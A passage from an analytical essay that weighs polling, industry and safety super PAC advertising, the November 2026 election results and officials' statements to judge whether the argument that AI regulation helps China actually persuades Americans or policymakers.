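Complacency about America's position in AI doesn't explain why so few people choose speed. Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. Measurements of AI models indicate that the United States is ahead. If fear of falling behind were enough to turn people against rules, it should already have done so.

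The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, less than two weeks after Trump cited China in rejecting Amodei's call for a slowdown. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

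Trump's speeches may still have persuaded some people. In February, before Amodei's essay and Trump's reply, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the figure at 63 percent, almost the same. Either September's arguments changed few minds, or those for and against a slowdown cancelled out. People can also think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular law.

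The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closer to a real debate by giving 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on each side. Its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and health care. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation, yet 79 percent then supported a government test before such systems could be used. Similarly, 60 to 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty banning autonomous weapons convincing, including that restraint could give enemies the upper hand, but 74 percent still supported the treaty. So people can find an argument about rivals convincing and still support the policy it opposes. Because everyone read both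 sides, the survey can't show how much any one argument moved them.

### The advertising

The American Edge Project used the argument in advertisements well before its 2025 campaign against state laws. From February to June 2024 it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw them, at two or three cents per person. The group warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake America, and in one advertisement it called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". It did not say which laws it meant. Many of the advertisements also targeted legislators indirectly, by asking people to write to their representatives.

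Meta gave the American Edge Project $38 million in 2019 and 2020, when the group mainly opposed antitrust measures. Doug Kelly, its chief executive, defended the group's 2024 campaign by saying that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace America as the world's technology leader. Axios' *New ad on the AI race* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the group committed a seven-figure sum to a television advertisement with the line "America can't lose this race to China". The advertisement also said that the winner would have to dominate in both open-source and closed AI, which suited Meta because it publishes open-weight models.

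Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, has far more money. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each and that Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. It lists the idea that regulation helps China among the network's beliefs. The network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, and that its director claimed "broad public demand" for one. A month later, a Fox News poll found that 24 percent of voters wanted Congress to oversee AI, 26 percent preferred the states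 and 28 percent preferred the industry itself.

Trump ally Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, also started a campaign with a planned budget of $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda, including keeping America ahead of China (MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*). Voters also heard replies to the China argument. Hyams (September 2026) called it "a self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* and argued that Chinese companies would probably slow down if the American ones they copy did. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI rules.

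### The November 2026 elections

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that the AI industry's super PACs "fell flat" while those favouring safety "won big". One of the industry's super PACs, Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which was the most it spent on any competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

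These results are weak evidence of whether the China argument persuades voters. Democrats won almost everywhere, and most Republicans backed by either side's super PACs lost. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but they may still have voted for the party they would have chosen anyway. Super PACs favouring rules also outspent the industry's, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million on Gage's count.

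Leading the Future avoided most of the races that would have tested its message. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

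Voters were clearer about data centres, deciding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The China argument is stronger for data centres than against disclosure laws, but it still lost, perhaps because residents cared more about their electricity bills or expected the same data centre to be built elsewhere. If enough places refuse, though, the country as a whole will be short of data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity.

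### Legislators and officials

A campaign can influence legislators without changing voters' minds. A legislator who has seen $8.1 million spent against Bores may drop a bill out of fear and cite China as the reason. Hashim expects that fear to fade after November, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Whether officials believe the argument is harder to establish. Andreessen's story about his two conversations in Washington and Sacks's "open secret" are testimony from people who saw the argument used, and nobody has checked them against a comparison group. According to Transformer, Washington officials ask two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment who is winning the AI race with China more than they ask almost anything else. A Senate Commerce Committee paper against state AI laws warned that America risked "ceding its dominance in the global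 AI race to China". Both show that the idea is common in Washington, but the people who use it may have believed it already or simply found it useful.

Governments also appoint people who already agree with them. Tarun Chhabra advised the Biden White House on technology before he joined Anthropic, and Transformer describes him as part of a group that favoured chip controls from early on. If officials like him shaped policy, they could have done so without companies persuading anybody. Better evidence would come from internal memos, or from comparing legislators' positions before and after companies briefed them.

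Officials who believe the US is in an AI race with China can also disagree about domestic rules. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, yet his administration adopted an executive order on AI, and Trump's team cited the same race as a reason for revoking it.
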